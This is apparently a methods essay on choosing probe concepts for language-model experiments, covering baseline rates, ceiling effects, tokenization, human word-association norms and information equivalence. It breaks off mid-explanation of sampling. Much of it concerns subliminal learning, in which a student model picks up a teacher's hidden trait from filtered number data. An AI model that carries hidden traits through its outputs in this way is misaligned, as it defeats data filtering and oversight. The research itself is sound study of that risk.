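# Choosing Probe Concepts with Few Prior Associations for Experiments on Model Behavior

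## What a probe concept is and how prior associations distort results

A probe concept is the animal, trait, word, name or fact that an experimenter chooses as the target of a manipulation in a study of a language model. A researcher testing whether a preference can pass from one model to another must pick a preference, usually a favorite animal. A researcher testing whether a model can notice interference with its own processing must pick a word to interfere with it, such as "bread". In both cases, the researcher is interested in the manipulation rather than the concept, and hopes that another concept would have given much the same result.

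A language model learns from a large body of text before any experiment begins, so it may already link a probe concept to other concepts, answers or behaviors. These links are called prior associations. For example, a model may name the dog in a fifth of its answers about favorite animals, or connect cats with the number nine. Such associations can produce an apparent effect when the manipulation did nothing, hide a real effect, or make the manipulation seem to affect one concept far more than another when it affected both equally.

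### Four kinds of experiment

In trait transfer, which the literature calls subliminal learning, a student model trains on data that comes from a teacher model and never mentions the teacher's trait. The experimenter then measures how often the student shows the trait. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeats the standard design with small open models. In this design, a system prompt (a standing instruction) tells the teacher that it loves, say, pandas and thinks about them all the time. The teacher then continues sequences of random numbers, a filter removes anything that refers to pandas, and the student, a copy of the original model, trains on 10,000 of the remaining sequences. A control student trains the same way on numbers from a model without the prompt. Both students answer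 neutral questions about their favorite animal, and the result is the difference in how often they name pandas.

A steering experiment adds a vector, a fixed direction, to the model's activations (the internal numbers it computes while processing text) and measures how far the output shifts towards a concept. A common way to compute the vector is to take the average activations under a prompt that induces the trait and subtract the average under a neutral prompt. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) uses this method.

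In concept injection, the experimenter also adds a concept's steering vector, but then asks the model whether it notices an injected thought and what the thought is about. A trial counts as a success if the model reports an injected thought and names the concept correctly. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, also required the model to report the thought before writing the concept word, since it could otherwise have inferred the answer from its own text. Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, passed about 20% of trials at the best setting.

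Experiments that fine-tune a model on new facts measure where those facts turn up afterwards. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, inserted single odd passages into training, each built around a keyword. One passage ties joy to the color vermilion. They measured memorization by dividing the keyword's probability in the original passage after training by its probability there before. They calculated the same ratio for other prompts on the same theme, such as the color of sand, to measure an effect they call priming.

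All four depend on comparing how probable the concept is in the model's output with and without the manipulation. Anything besides the manipulation that changes either probability also affects the result.

### Six distortions

The baseline rate is the frequency or probability with which the untreated model gives the concept as its answer. If a model already names the dog in 97 of 100 answers, a stronger preference for dogs can raise that rate by at most three percentage points, which is called a ceiling effect. A floor effect occurs when a concept starts so close to zero that it can become much more likely and still never appear in a few hundred answers.

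High baselines are also less stable. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, tracked the probability of twelve animals in five small open models while the models trained on numbers from a source with no animal preference. The higher an animal's starting probability, the more it fluctuated, with a correlation of 0.87 over the 60 pairs of model and animal. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probability of "dog" fell from 19.9% to 4.2% after training on purely random numbers. Numbers from a teacher with a dog preference took it to 6.4%, and numbers from the same model without a preference left it at 20.4%. The dog trait therefore appears to transfer slightly when the control is random numbers, but to transfer backwards when the control is numbers from the model without a preference.

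A concept can also distort results when its meaning implies the behavior being measured. If steering towards "wolf" makes a model's answers more aggressive, the steering may have changed something general, or the answers may simply resemble text about wolves. Associations like this can also affect training data. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, give the example of a model with a preference for cats that writes more nines because cats have nine lives. A student model trained on those numbers would then learn about cats from an ordinary association. Blank and colleagues had a second model flag such sequences, and gave it examples including 4 for paws, 24 for whiskers and the character codes that spell "cat".

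The risk from prior associations looks small for number sequences. Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to the weights of both teacher and student, which should blur any learned meanings, but transfer increased by a factor of 1.9 in one model and 1.3 in the other. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish a trait teacher's numbers from control numbers, and it scored 0.53, where chance is 0.50. Neither check covers the outcome measure, where the wolf's associations cause the problem.

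Related concepts can move along with the target. Pushing a model towards "wolf" might also make "fox" and "dog" more likely, and an experimenter who recorded only "wolf" would report a specific change when the model had shifted towards canines in general. Sun and colleagues observed a similar spread between related questions. After the passage about joy, a model used "vermilion" for sand, polluted water and human skin, while the keyword was much less likely after prompts on other themes, such as countries or jobs. Experimenters usually guard against such errors by also measuring a comparison concept of the same kind as the target. Unrelated prompts help too. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) measured the target animal's probability after arithmetic and general-knowledge prompts, and found that transfer was concentrated on the target and much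 stronger on preference questions. This result is reassuring for number data and a model of 160 million parameters, but other experiments still need their own checks.

A model also represents some concepts more strongly than others, so injecting different concepts at the same strength may have different effects. At a single injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 recognized abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal" best, and Lindsey reports that it failed to recognize some concepts at strengths that were enough for others. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, asked three open models to identify which of ten positions in a text had received an injected vector. The concepts that the models located well differed from the rest mainly in how well the internal change aligned with the workings of certain attention heads, which carry information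 between positions, and less in the size of that change. Increasing the injection strength may therefore not make a weakly represented concept behave like a strongly represented one.

When the model has to name the concept, its default guess, the answer it tends to give when it has no information about the right one, can distort the results. If "apple" is both the injected concept and the model's default guess, a correct answer doesn't show that the model identified the concept. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that "apple" was the most common wrong guess in both models tested.

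A concept's form can also distort results. Form includes how many tokens (the chunks in which a model reads text) the name takes up, how it is spelled, how it sounds and where it stands in a list. A three-token name can score lower than a one-token name merely because it is longer, and the obvious correction, averaging the scores per token, can also mislead. Velmurugan (2026), in *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, tested whether particular animals and numbers go together in a model's answers. In two Qwen3 models, which split numbers into digits, averaging per token gave positive correlations of about 0.10 and 0.23. These dropped to about −0.05 and −0.03 when Velmurugan scaled one-, two- and three-digit numbers separately, which showed that the apparent link came from a difference between short and long numbers.

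Spelling is easier to deal with. Yanagisawa and colleagues add up the probabilities of "dragon" and "Dragon", with and without a leading space, because measuring only one form would miss some of the probability. Position can matter a great deal. In Zou and colleagues' task, Gemma-3-12B found the right place in 84% of trials when digits labeled the ten candidates in order, but in 39% when number words labeled them in random order. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a preference test with panels of six animal pictures, balanced across the six positions so that a habit of choosing the first picture isn't mistaken for a preference for lions. Sound may also give an invented name such as "Grazk" harsher connotations than "Lumiel" before anyone has given either a meaning.

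### Two animals and one push

The following example uses invented numbers throughout. Before training, a model names the dog in 20% of its answers and the otter in 0.1%. Training on dog data and on otter data then has exactly the same strength: each multiplies the odds of its animal by ten. (The odds are the probability of the answer divided by the probability of all other answers, so 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25.)

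| Invented numbers | Dog | Otter |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline rate | 20% | 0.1% |
| Rate after training | 71.4% | 0.99% |
| Gain in percentage points | 51.4 | 0.9 |
| Rate after divided by rate before | 3.6 | 9.9 |
| Change in the logarithm of the odds | 2.3 | 2.3 |

The dog seems to transfer nearly sixty times as well as the otter when measured in percentage points, but the otter comes out ahead by almost three to one when measured by the ratio of the two rates. Neither ranking reflects a difference in the push. Sampling can also hide the otter's transfer. In 200 answers from the trained model, there is about a 14% chance that no otter appears, and the experimenter would then record that the trait does not transfer.

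The change in log-odds is the same for the two animals here only because the example assumes a push that acts on odds. Real training may not work that way, and van der Weijden and colleagues warn that the size of the log-odds ratio also depends heavily on the baseline. Their Qwen student named Donald Trump in about 78% of answers after training on numbers from a teacher that preferred him, while the control student named him in 0.06%. That is a log-odds ratio of about 8.6. A politician whom the control student named in 20% of answers would have to reach 99.9% to match it.

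### Why "no associations" is the wrong target

No probe concept is completely free of associations. Even a made-up word consists of familiar tokens and resembles real words, and the model gives it some probability in every context. Unfamiliarity also has effects of its own, so the least expected word is not a neutral choice. Sun and colleagues found that a keyword spread to other contexts mainly when, before training, the model had given it a probability below about one in a thousand in the training passage.

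The more serious objection is that a concept the model barely represents may show no effect at all. Blank and colleagues steered some teachers with vectors that clearly changed their style, such as one for pirate talk, and others with vectors that changed it only weakly, for Gen-Z slang and baby talk. Students trained on the resulting numbers always picked up the vector, but they picked up the style only when the vector was a strong one. The same account explains why some animals do not transfer. Random directions are the extreme case because they represent no particular concept. Lindsey had to inject them at a much greater strength than concept vectors before Claude Opus 4.1 reported anything, and even then it did so in only 9 of 100 trials. In Zou and colleagues' location task, random directions of the same size as the concept vectors left accuracy below chance. A null result with a weak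 concept is therefore hard to interpret, because the manipulation may have failed, or it may have worked inside the model but the concept had too little meaning to affect the output.

An experimenter can reasonably ask for a concept whose associations are known, irrelevant to the outcome and equal across conditions. To know the associations, the experimenter has to measure them in the model under study before the manipulation, because they vary between models. The figure for "dog", for example, is 19.9% in Qwen2.5-3B and 0.8% in Llama-3-8B. Whether an association is irrelevant depends on the outcome, so "wolf" may work well in a study of whether animal preferences transfer but badly in a study of whether hostility does. Equality is the hardest to secure, because a control student removes only the changes that training causes without the trait. It doesn't remove one animal's initial advantage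 over another or any difference in how strongly the model represents the two.

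## How psychologists measure the associations of words

Psychologists studying human memory faced the same problem more than a century before anyone fine-tuned a language model. People already know the words they are asked to memorize, and this knowledge makes some lists easier than others. Psychologists first tried to avoid the effects of prior learning by using meaningless material. That only partly worked, so they began to measure the associations instead. In this practice, called norming, one group of people responds to the candidate items before the experiment, and the experimenter uses their responses to choose items for the participants.

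### From nonsense syllables to association values

In *Memory* (1885), the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus tested only himself, using syllables he built by placing a vowel sound between two consonants. He allowed 19 opening consonants, 11 vowels and diphthongs, and 11 closing consonants, which gives about 2,300 syllables. He mixed them, drew them at random to form series, and set each used syllable aside until he had used them all. He read a series aloud repeatedly at a fixed pace until he could recite it without hesitating.

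Ebbinghaus memorized nonsense syllables instead of poetry or prose because a passage can be narrative in one place and funny in the next, and a striking line can bring back old memories. Although very few of his syllables meant anything, some series were much harder to learn than others, for reasons he could hardly identify. When he memorized cantos of Byron's *Don Juan*, his results varied no more than they did for nonsense series that took about as long to learn. He suspected that the differences between nonsense series arose because his native German had made some combinations of letters and syllables more familiar to him than others. Invented words carry the same risk in experiments on language models.

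Ebbinghaus drew the syllables at random, which spread the differences between them over many series, so these differences tended to cancel out in the averages. Random drawing also kept his expectations from influencing which syllables he used. An experimenter who uses a single invented word in each condition gets neither benefit.

In 1928 the psychologist J. A. Glaze measured how much meaning nonsense syllables have. *Catalog of scaled verbal material* (Brown, 1976) summarizes the procedure. Glaze showed 2,019 syllables to 15 students at Colorado College, each for three seconds. The student named an association if it took one or two words, said "yes" if it was longer, and stayed silent if the syllable meant nothing. A syllable's association value is the percentage of students who responded. With only 15 students, one more response raises the value by almost seven percentage points, so small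 differences between syllables mean little.

E. J. Archer repeated the exercise in 1960 with 2,480 three-letter combinations, this time including real words. Brown reports that 335 students took part, while Mickelson (1968), in *Meaningfulness (m) in Children's Verbal Learning*, reports 216. The students answered "yes" if they thought an item was a word, sounded like a word, or reminded them of one, or if they could use it in a sentence. Archer's association value is the percentage of "yes" answers. This test is looser than Glaze's because sounding like a word is enough to pass it, so 60% on one scale doesn't correspond to 60% on the other.

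Both scales share a weakness. An item that reminds everyone of one thing scores 100%, and so does an item that reminds everyone of a dozen things. C. E. Noble had already dealt with this in 1952 by counting associations. He gave 119 US airmen 96 two-syllable items, of which about 20% were invented, 35% were rare words and 45% were common ones. For each item, the airmen had 60 seconds to write down all the other words it brought to mind. Noble called the score *m*, for meaningfulness:

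*m* = total number of responses to the item ÷ number of people

The values ranged from 0.99 to 9.61. Noble had the item printed repeatedly down the left side of the page and told the airmen to think back to it after every response. Without this precaution, someone who started from "otter" might write "river", then "bank", then "money", and the later responses would be associations of "river" and "bank" rather than "otter".

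Noble's scale was very stable among adults. When he and G. V. C. Parker repeated the test with 100 college students in 1960, the new values correlated at 0.97 with the old ones. Mickelson used the same method with 135 nine-year-olds and 120 nouns. "House" scored 8.41, "chicken" 6.56, "gold" 3.44 and the lowest noun 0.41.

A quicker method is to ask people how many associations an item has. In 1961 Noble had 200 students rate 2,100 syllables on a five-point scale from "none" to "very many". Ratings and counts agree closely in adults, with a correlation of about 0.91, but one can rise while the other falls. *Effect of contextual meaningfulness on the rated meaningfulness and recall of words* describes an earlier experiment by Amster and Battig, who placed the same words among items with more associations. People then rated the words as having fewer associations, although they produced more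 when asked to list them. People rate an item partly by comparing it with the others on the list, so an experimenter should have all the candidates rated alongside the same items.

### How association value affects learning

The usual test was paired-associate learning, in which people memorize pairs of items and then try to produce the second item when they see the first. In other experiments, people recalled whole lists, either in any order or in a fixed one. Items with more associations were generally easier to learn. Hinck, in *The Effect of Association Value of Nonsense Syllables*, cites J. P. Guilford's finding that people need about a third as many trials to learn three-letter words as the same number of nonsense syllables. Mickelson found an advantage for high-*m* nouns in four experiments with children. She controlled for word frequency, length, concreteness and the associations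 between items on the list, so these are unlikely to explain the advantage.

The cause is less certain for syllables, because those with more associations also tend to be easier to say and quicker to recognize. *Effects of familiarization associative reaction time and meaningfulness of response terms* reports that Underwood and Schulz attributed the advantage to pronounceability, whereas Goss attributed it to the speed of recognition. An experimenter who picks syllables by association value alone may therefore also be varying how easy they are to say or how quickly they are recognized.

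The advantage of having many associations can reverse among familiar words. *A comparison of the effectiveness of word Imagery and meaningfulness* separately varied how easily people can picture nouns and how many associations the nouns have. Nouns that were easy to picture were much easier to learn. Having more associations had only a negative effect, mainly because people recalled nouns with few associations better when the pair was hard to picture.

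The effect of associations also depends on the outcome measure. Among the experiments Mickelson reviews, one by J. A. McNulty found that material with few associations was harder to recall but easier to recognize. Another, by Ekstrand and Underwood, found no difference in how much people retained once they had learned both kinds of material equally well. Similarly, a concept with more associations won't necessarily produce a larger effect on every measure of a language model's behavior. The model might name such a concept more easily but have more trouble distinguishing it from similar concepts.

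Silverstein (1968), in *Can the superior learnability of meaningful and pleasant words be transferred*, tested whether syllables take on the properties of words they are learned with. Words with many associations were learned faster, but the syllables paired with them were neither learned faster nor rated more meaningful. But syllables paired with pleasant words came to seem more pleasant in the experiment with men, though not in the one with women. On this evidence, a word's emotional tone is more likely than its number of associations to spread to neutral material.

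### Modern norms

Researchers can now look up many properties of common words without collecting any data. The norms most useful for choosing a probe concept are these:

| Norm | What participants do | Score | Confound it helps control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free association | Write the first related word that a cue brings to mind | Share of participants who give each response | Links from the target to comparison concepts or to the measured behavior |
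| Category production | List members of a category, such as animals, against the clock | Share of participants who name each member | High baseline rates and default guesses |
| Concreteness | Rate how directly the senses can experience what the word means | Average rating | Differences between concrete and abstract concepts |
| Valence | Rate how pleasant or unpleasant the word is | Average rating | Effects of emotional tone |
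| Familiarity | Rate how often they have seen, heard or used the word | Average or rescaled rating | Unequal experience of the concepts |
| Word frequency | Nothing: researchers count the word in a body of text or speech | Occurrences per million words | Unequal exposure to the words |

The most widely used free-association norms in English come from Nelson, McEvoy and Schreiber's *The University of South Florida Free Association, Rhyme, and Word Fragment Norms* (2004). Participants saw a cue such as "book" beside a blank and filled in the first related word they thought of, perhaps "read". Nelson and colleagues collected nearly three-quarters of a million responses to 5,019 cues from more than 6,000 people, with an average of 149 people per cue. For example, if 30 out of 150 people answered "dog" with "cat", the strength of the association from "dog" to "cat" would be 0.20. The strength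 from "cat" to "dog" is measured separately and may be quite different.

A missing response doesn't prove that two words are unrelated. If 1% of people would answer a cue with a particular word, there is still about a 22% chance that none of 149 participants will do so. Asking for a single response also favors each person's strongest association. The Small World of Words project, which covers more than 12,000 English cues and has drawn on over 90,000 participants, therefore collects three responses to each cue. *Word associations*, which presents norms for 1,424 Dutch words, finds that three responses reveal weaker associations that one response misses. These can matter a great deal in a probe concept. For example, someone who plans to measure hostility should worry about the association between "wolf" and "danger", even though people might answer "dog" or "howl" first.

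Two concepts can also be closely related even if people rarely give one as a response to the other. In 1967 Garskof, Houston and Mednick took 32 words from people's associations with "mutton" and "sheep", collected associations to each, and calculated how much the responses to each pair overlapped. An experimenter can use the same calculation to find comparison concepts that may change along with the target. If "wolf" and "fox" call up many of the same words, a rise in "fox" after training on "wolf" would be unsurprising, so the experimenter would also want to include a less related animal in the comparison.

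Category production is the closest human counterpart to a model's baseline rate. Battig and Montague (1969) read out 56 category names to 442 students at two universities, who had 30 seconds to write down as many members of each category as they could. The published tables show how many students named each member and how many named it first. The count of first responses is especially relevant to a study that asks for one favorite animal, although the first animal people think of may not be their favorite.

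Most rating norms follow the same pattern. In 1969, for example, W. P. Brown and D. M. J. Ure had 353 students at Aberdeen University rate 650 words on seven-point scales for goodness, pleasantness, emotional intensity, concreteness and how readily the word leads to other ideas. Each student rated a little over half the words. More recent sets are far larger. Brysbaert, Warriner and Kuperman published valence ratings for nearly 14,000 English words in 2013 and concreteness ratings for about 40,000 in 2014.

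Ratings of general pleasantness may be too coarse for some experiments. "Grief" and "knife" might both be rated low, but only "knife" suggests violence. Norms for a narrower property, such as hostility, can help. In 1961, A. H. Buss had 138 students rate 185 words for hostility, and dropped 39 of the words because their ratings varied too much. This is a useful precedent because an average in the middle of the scale can mean either that everyone finds a word mildly hostile or that people strongly disagree about it.

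Familiarity ratings and frequency counts measure similar things, but each has its own errors. A count depends on the texts counted and combines every meaning of a spelling. The total for "seal" includes the animal, the wax stamp and the closing of envelopes. Asking people how familiar they are with seals as animals avoids this problem, but their answers depend on memory. J. H. Bowen combined the two methods in 1969 by collecting familiarity ratings for 420 nouns, with equal numbers of animals, occupations, articles of dress and personal names at each of three levels of frequency. An experimenter who wants six equally familiar animals needs norms of this kind, which compare animals with one another.

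Many of these properties are correlated. When psychologists assembled 51 measures for the same 125 words, a factor analysis, which looks for groups of measures that vary together, reduced them to six factors. Controlling for associations is therefore more manageable than the number of published norms suggests, but choosing concepts for one property will usually change others.

### Names that signal more than one attribute

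Social scientists faced a similar problem when they used names to study discrimination. In a typical experiment, researchers send employers or landlords applications that are alike except for the applicant's name, chosen to suggest a particular race. They attribute any difference in replies to the applicant's apparent race. This works only if the name suggests nothing else that affects the replies.

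In *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?* (2017), S. Michael Gaddis asked survey respondents which race they associated with various first names, shown with or without a last name. Respondents were less likely to identify names such as Jalen and Nia as Black than names such as DaShawn and Tanisha. Birth records show that more educated Black mothers more often choose Jalen and Nia, while less educated Black mothers more often choose DaShawn and Tanisha. The names that signal race most clearly are therefore also tied to social class. If "Tanisha" receives fewer replies from employers than a name that people read as white, the employers may have reacted to race, assumed class or both. Switching to "Nia" weakens the signals of both class and race, which could make discrimination look smaller than it is.

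Researchers can address this by having a separate group of people judge each candidate name for race, parents' education, age and anything else likely to affect the replies. They can then choose names that differ clearly in perceived race and are as similar as possible on the other attributes.

In *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (2018), Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Devin Caughey stated the general condition, information equivalence, for surveys that describe a hypothetical situation and change one detail, such as whether a country is a democracy. Respondents who read "democracy" also infer other things about the country, including where it is. Information equivalence holds if the changed detail affects what respondents believe about the intended attribute and their other beliefs about the situation are the same, on average, across versions of the survey.

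In the simplest case, where the effects of different beliefs add up, the result of such an experiment has two parts:

difference in outcome = *a* × Δ*D* + *b* × Δ*B*

Here Δ*D* is the change in belief about the intended attribute, Δ*B* is the change in belief about a background attribute, and *a* and *b* are the effects of each belief on the outcome. The researcher wants to measure the first part. Information equivalence makes Δ*B* zero, so the second part disappears. Suppose that a name reduces replies by two percentage points because of race and by three because of class. The experiment will show a drop of five points, and the researcher won't be able to tell from the replies how much of it is due to each.

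Assigning names at random makes the groups of employers who see each name alike, but it does not stop a name from suggesting several things at once. A name used to study one trait should affect employers' responses only through that trait, a condition similar to the exclusion restriction in economics.

Researchers can look for violations with placebo tests, which are questions about attributes that the manipulation should not affect. If readers of "democracy" and readers of "dictatorship" place the country on different continents, the two versions of the survey are not equivalent. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey also compared three ways to prevent the problem. Encouraging respondents to think about the situation in the abstract did not work. Stating background details made the two groups' beliefs more similar about those details and closely related ones, but not about others. Adding a chance event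 to the story, so that whether the country becomes a democracy depends on luck, can reduce differences in all background beliefs but creates other difficulties.

### Does information equivalence apply to language models?

The condition applies almost unchanged when the probe concept appears in a prompt. A model that reads two résumés with different names can associate each name with a social class, much as an employer can. The researcher can run a placebo test by asking the model about the applicant's parents or neighborhood. This is easier than with people because the researcher can ask each question in a fresh copy of the conversation, so earlier questions can't influence the answer. The researcher can also add the parents' occupations to both résumés, though the findings on human respondents suggest that this would hold constant only the stated details and closely related ones.

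Training and steering experiments need a different formulation because the experimenter changes the model itself, and there is no imaginary country or applicant for the model to form beliefs about. A workable equivalent is that replacing one target concept with another should affect the measured outcome only through the property under study. Whether a concept meets this condition depends on the outcome. The wolf, for example, suits a study of animal preferences better than a study of aggression.

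Some experiments on models have already included, in effect, a placebo test. Tang and colleagues used arithmetic prompts, and Sun and colleagues used prompts on unrelated themes. Such tests cover only the prompts that researchers think to try.

The remedies from survey research are less useful here because number sequences contain no story to which an experimenter could add background details. The experiment therefore depends more on the choice of concept. The experimenter must also decide beforehand what belongs to the concept. If steering towards "wolf" makes a model write about packs and forests, that may be part of representing a wolf at all. In that case, an experimenter who used a placebo question about forests would see a fault where there is none.

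### Using human norms to choose concepts for a model

Human norms are a sensible place to start a search. They cover thousands of words and are free to consult, and language models learn from text written by people who have these associations. If many people answer "cat" with "nine lives", an experimenter who plans to train on numbers has good reason to check the model for that link. If a link is missing from the norms, that is weaker evidence about the model, because its training text covers far more subjects than any participant has read about, and it may have learned connections that few people would think of in a minute.

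Word-association norms transfer poorly, even between groups of people. Mickelson describes a comparison in which children in Victoria, British Columbia, gave significantly different responses from published children's norms for 33 of 50 words. In another, the number of associations that fourth-graders gave correlated with college students' ratings at only 0.66 for boys and 0.58 for girls, although the difference in method may explain part of this. Norms also become dated. The South Florida researchers began collecting responses in the 1970s, before "tweet" had anything to do with social media. A model trained on recent text could easily have a different strongest association for a word from the one in the tables.

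A free-association score also describes a group. A strength of 0.20 means that one person in five gave a response, and the other four may never have thought of it. For a model, 0.20 would be the probability that one system gives that response to one prompt, and it could change with the wording or the sampling settings. A model sampled 149 times may give the same answer nearly every time, even where 149 people would give dozens of different ones.

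A property of a word, such as its concreteness, may affect people and models differently. In several experiments that Mickelson reviews, people remembered concrete nouns better than abstract ones, but in Lindsey's injection experiments, Claude Opus 4.1 recognized abstract nouns most easily. These results do not contradict each other, because remembering a word and detecting an injected vector are different tasks. But they do mean that an experimenter cannot assume that a model will detect concepts with equal concreteness ratings equally easily, or that the more concrete of two words will be easier to detect.

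Human norms don't include how many tokens a name takes up, how strongly a model represents a concept internally, or how often it gives that concept as an answer to the experiment's exact question. The experimenter has to test the model itself to measure these.

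## Measuring a model's associations before the experiment

Norming a model has one large advantage over norming people, because a model computes a probability for every possible next token before it produces any, while a person's answer doesn't show which others came close. An experimenter who can read those probabilities can learn a concept's baseline rate almost exactly. Otherwise, the experimenter has to collect and count answers, and needs far more of them than most people expect.

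### Writing the prompts

A baseline rate depends on the wording of the question. Even "Name a word" and "Pick a random word" produce different default answers, so measuring a baseline starts with a large set of differently worded prompts. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) found that rewording a benchmark question changed the results more than asking it again did. Five attempts spread over five wordings were 1.1 to 9.7 percentage points more likely to include a correct answer than five attempts at one wording, and 0.5 to 11.3 points less likely to be correct every time. There is little reason to expect steadier answers to a question with no right answer, such as one about a favorite animal.

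Fifty prompts is a common number. Hadley and Gultepe scored 55 animals on 50 questions, which ranged from a request to name a favorite animal in one word to "Which single animal speaks to your soul?" If a study compares categories, the prompts should match across them. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) turned its animal questions into plant questions by changing the noun, so a difference between the categories can't come from the phrasing.

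The experimenter should also choose concepts using one set of prompts and measure the outcome on another. A concept that ranks first on 50 prompts probably does so partly because of their particular wording, so its rate will tend to look less extreme on new prompts. Using separate sets avoids mistaking that shift for an effect of training.

### How Tang and colleagues ranked animals

Tang and colleagues worked with base models, which continue text but have not learned to answer questions, so they rewrote the usual questions as unfinished sentences, such as "My favorite animal is the". The natural next word after "the" is a singular noun in lower case, so they could read the probability of " dog" directly, without adding up the probabilities of "dogs", "Dog" and other forms.

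They began with 98 animals and kept the 46 whose names are single tokens. For each animal they averaged the exact probability over 50 prompts:

baseline rate of an animal = (1 ÷ 50) × sum over the prompts of P(animal | prompt)

The reported rates range from about 0.11% to 1.24% in the models with 160 million parameters, and reach 2.64% in a model with 410 million. Rankings varied between models, but "dog" was always first or second. The main experiments used the dog, cat, rabbit, pig, lion and elephant, which ranked in the top 15 in all of these models.

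Tang and colleagues wanted fine-tuning to amplify a preference that every base model could already express, which is the opposite of looking for the concept with the lowest baseline. This suited their study, which compares how well many different models send and receive a preference. If they had used an animal that one model barely represents, a transfer might have failed because of the animal rather than the pair of models.

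Choosing a favored animal also carried little risk of a ceiling effect, because even a favored animal has a rate of only around 1% in these models. When teacher and student came from the same model, training raised the target animal's probability by 29 to 47 percentage points, which left room for further increases. The same rule could fail badly in a chat model that already names the dog in most of its answers. For such a model, an experimenter would do better to choose from the upper part of the ranking but set a maximum rate.

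Dropping the other 52 animals tilted the list towards familiar ones before the ranking began, because tokenizers tend to give single tokens to common words. The study also provides little evidence about animals that models disfavor. Tang and colleagues tested what predicts transfer across 102 teachers with a dog preference, but every student started from the same model, so their baseline for "dog" was identical and could not explain any differences in transfer.

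To check whether training had made the target animal more likely after any prompt, they used 20 unrelated prompts, such as "Two plus two is" and "A ripe banana is usually". The animal's probability rose by only 1.8 percentage points on these. It is worth running the same prompts before training too, to see whether the model already prefers an animal. If an animal's name has a probability of 1% after "My favorite animal is the" and 0.9% after "Two plus two is", the model has no particular preference for that animal.

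### Reading exact probabilities

An experimenter with access to the model's output probabilities can read them just before the model selects a token. As *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) points out, a single reading gives the quantity that repeated sampling only estimates. Each reading covers the whole vocabulary, so scoring all 46 animals on 50 prompts takes only 50 computations. Sampling would need about 91,000 answers to estimate a rate of 0.11% with a standard error of one-tenth of that rate.

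A token's probability is not always the probability of a word. The token " bear" can be the start of "bearish", and " dog" the start of "dogma". Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, derive a correction for tokenizers that mark where words begin, which include those of the GPT models, Pythia and Mistral:

P(word | context) = P(word's tokens | context) × *E* ÷ *S*

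Here *E* is the probability that a new word starts right after these tokens, and *S* is the probability that a new word starts right after the context. If " dog" has a probability of 1%, *E* is 0.97 and *S* is 0.995, then the word "dog" has a probability of about 0.975%. Without the correction, the figure for "dog" includes the probability of "dogma". *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* (2024) proves that the probabilities of all words can then add up to more than 1. Pimentel and Meister found that the correction significantly changed the measurements in two earlier analyses but not their conclusions. It will rarely change the order of a list of animals, but it could matter for a name that begins many longer words.

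To find the probability of a name with several tokens, the experimenter multiplies the probability of the first token by the probability of the second given the first, and so on. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) also includes the probability that the answer ends there, to compare complete answers of different lengths. This method avoids the per-token averages that misled Velmurugan in the first analysis of animals and numbers.

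Some researchers divide each candidate's probability by the total for all candidates. If "otter" has a probability of 1% and all the listed animals together have 10%, its share is 10%, but the model would name it in only one answer in a hundred. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026), which studies how models choose numbers, also distinguishes scores within a set of candidates from the frequencies of free answers. The experimenter should report the total alongside the shares. In *Do large language models rank moral values?* the total was close to 1 for every model, so dividing by it made almost no difference.

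Any text before the answer can also change the probabilities. If the model writes out its reasoning before naming an animal in the real experiment, the experimenter has to measure the baseline by having the model generate the reasoning many times and measuring the probability of "dog" after each version, rather than immediately after the question.

### Sampling answers instead

Many commercial services return probabilities only for the few most likely tokens. If a concept isn't among them, the experimenter learns only that its probability is no higher than the lowest one listed. The experimenter can instead collect answers and count how often the concept appears.

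These answers should come from the same temperature as the experiment, because temperature controls how strongly sampling favors the most likely tokens. At temperature *T*, the ratio between two tokens' probabilities is raised to the power 1/*T*. If "dog" has a probability of 50% and "otter" 1% at a temperature of 1, the model answers "dog" 50 times as often. At 0.2, the ratio is 50 to the fifth power, or more than 300 million to one, so the model almost never answers "otter".

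In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B choose a destination for an air traveler leaving Indianapolis. At a temperature of 0.2, the model chose Chicago's O'Hare airport in all 300 answers. At 1.0, it chose O'Hare 97% of the time and Midway, Chicago's other main airport, the rest. When they instead asked the model to state a probability for each of 300 airports, a single reply covered about 35 destinations.

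Huang and colleagues adopted the second method because it shows far more of the distribution. But it is the wrong method for measuring a baseline rate, since stated percentages can poorly predict what a model will answer. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) compared stated percentages with token probabilities on questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll. When three models predicted the opinions of a particular country, the two measures disagreed about the most likely answer on 37% of questions. The stated percentages were also much more evenly spread. An experimenter can use them to find candidates that a few hundred answers would miss, but should then measure the candidates' rates another way.

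### What small samples miss

A model's common answers take fewer replies to settle than its rare ones. Huang and colleagues collected up to 20 stated distributions for each question. In the pooled results, the top five destinations soon stopped changing, but the full list kept growing. It went from 19 destinations in the first reply to 32 after 20 replies for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and from 29 to 100 for the 8-billion-parameter one. The less likely destinations also varied about twice as much from one reply to the next as the top five. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly because small fluctuations look large relative to small probabilities. Still, anyone looking for a probe concept with a low baseline is mainly concerned with the rare answers.

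Counting answers makes the problem worse, because a rare concept usually doesn't appear at all. Suppose that an experimenter wants to know whether a model names the otter in 0.1% or 1% of its answers. The chance of seeing no otter in *n* independent answers is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*, where *p* is the true rate:

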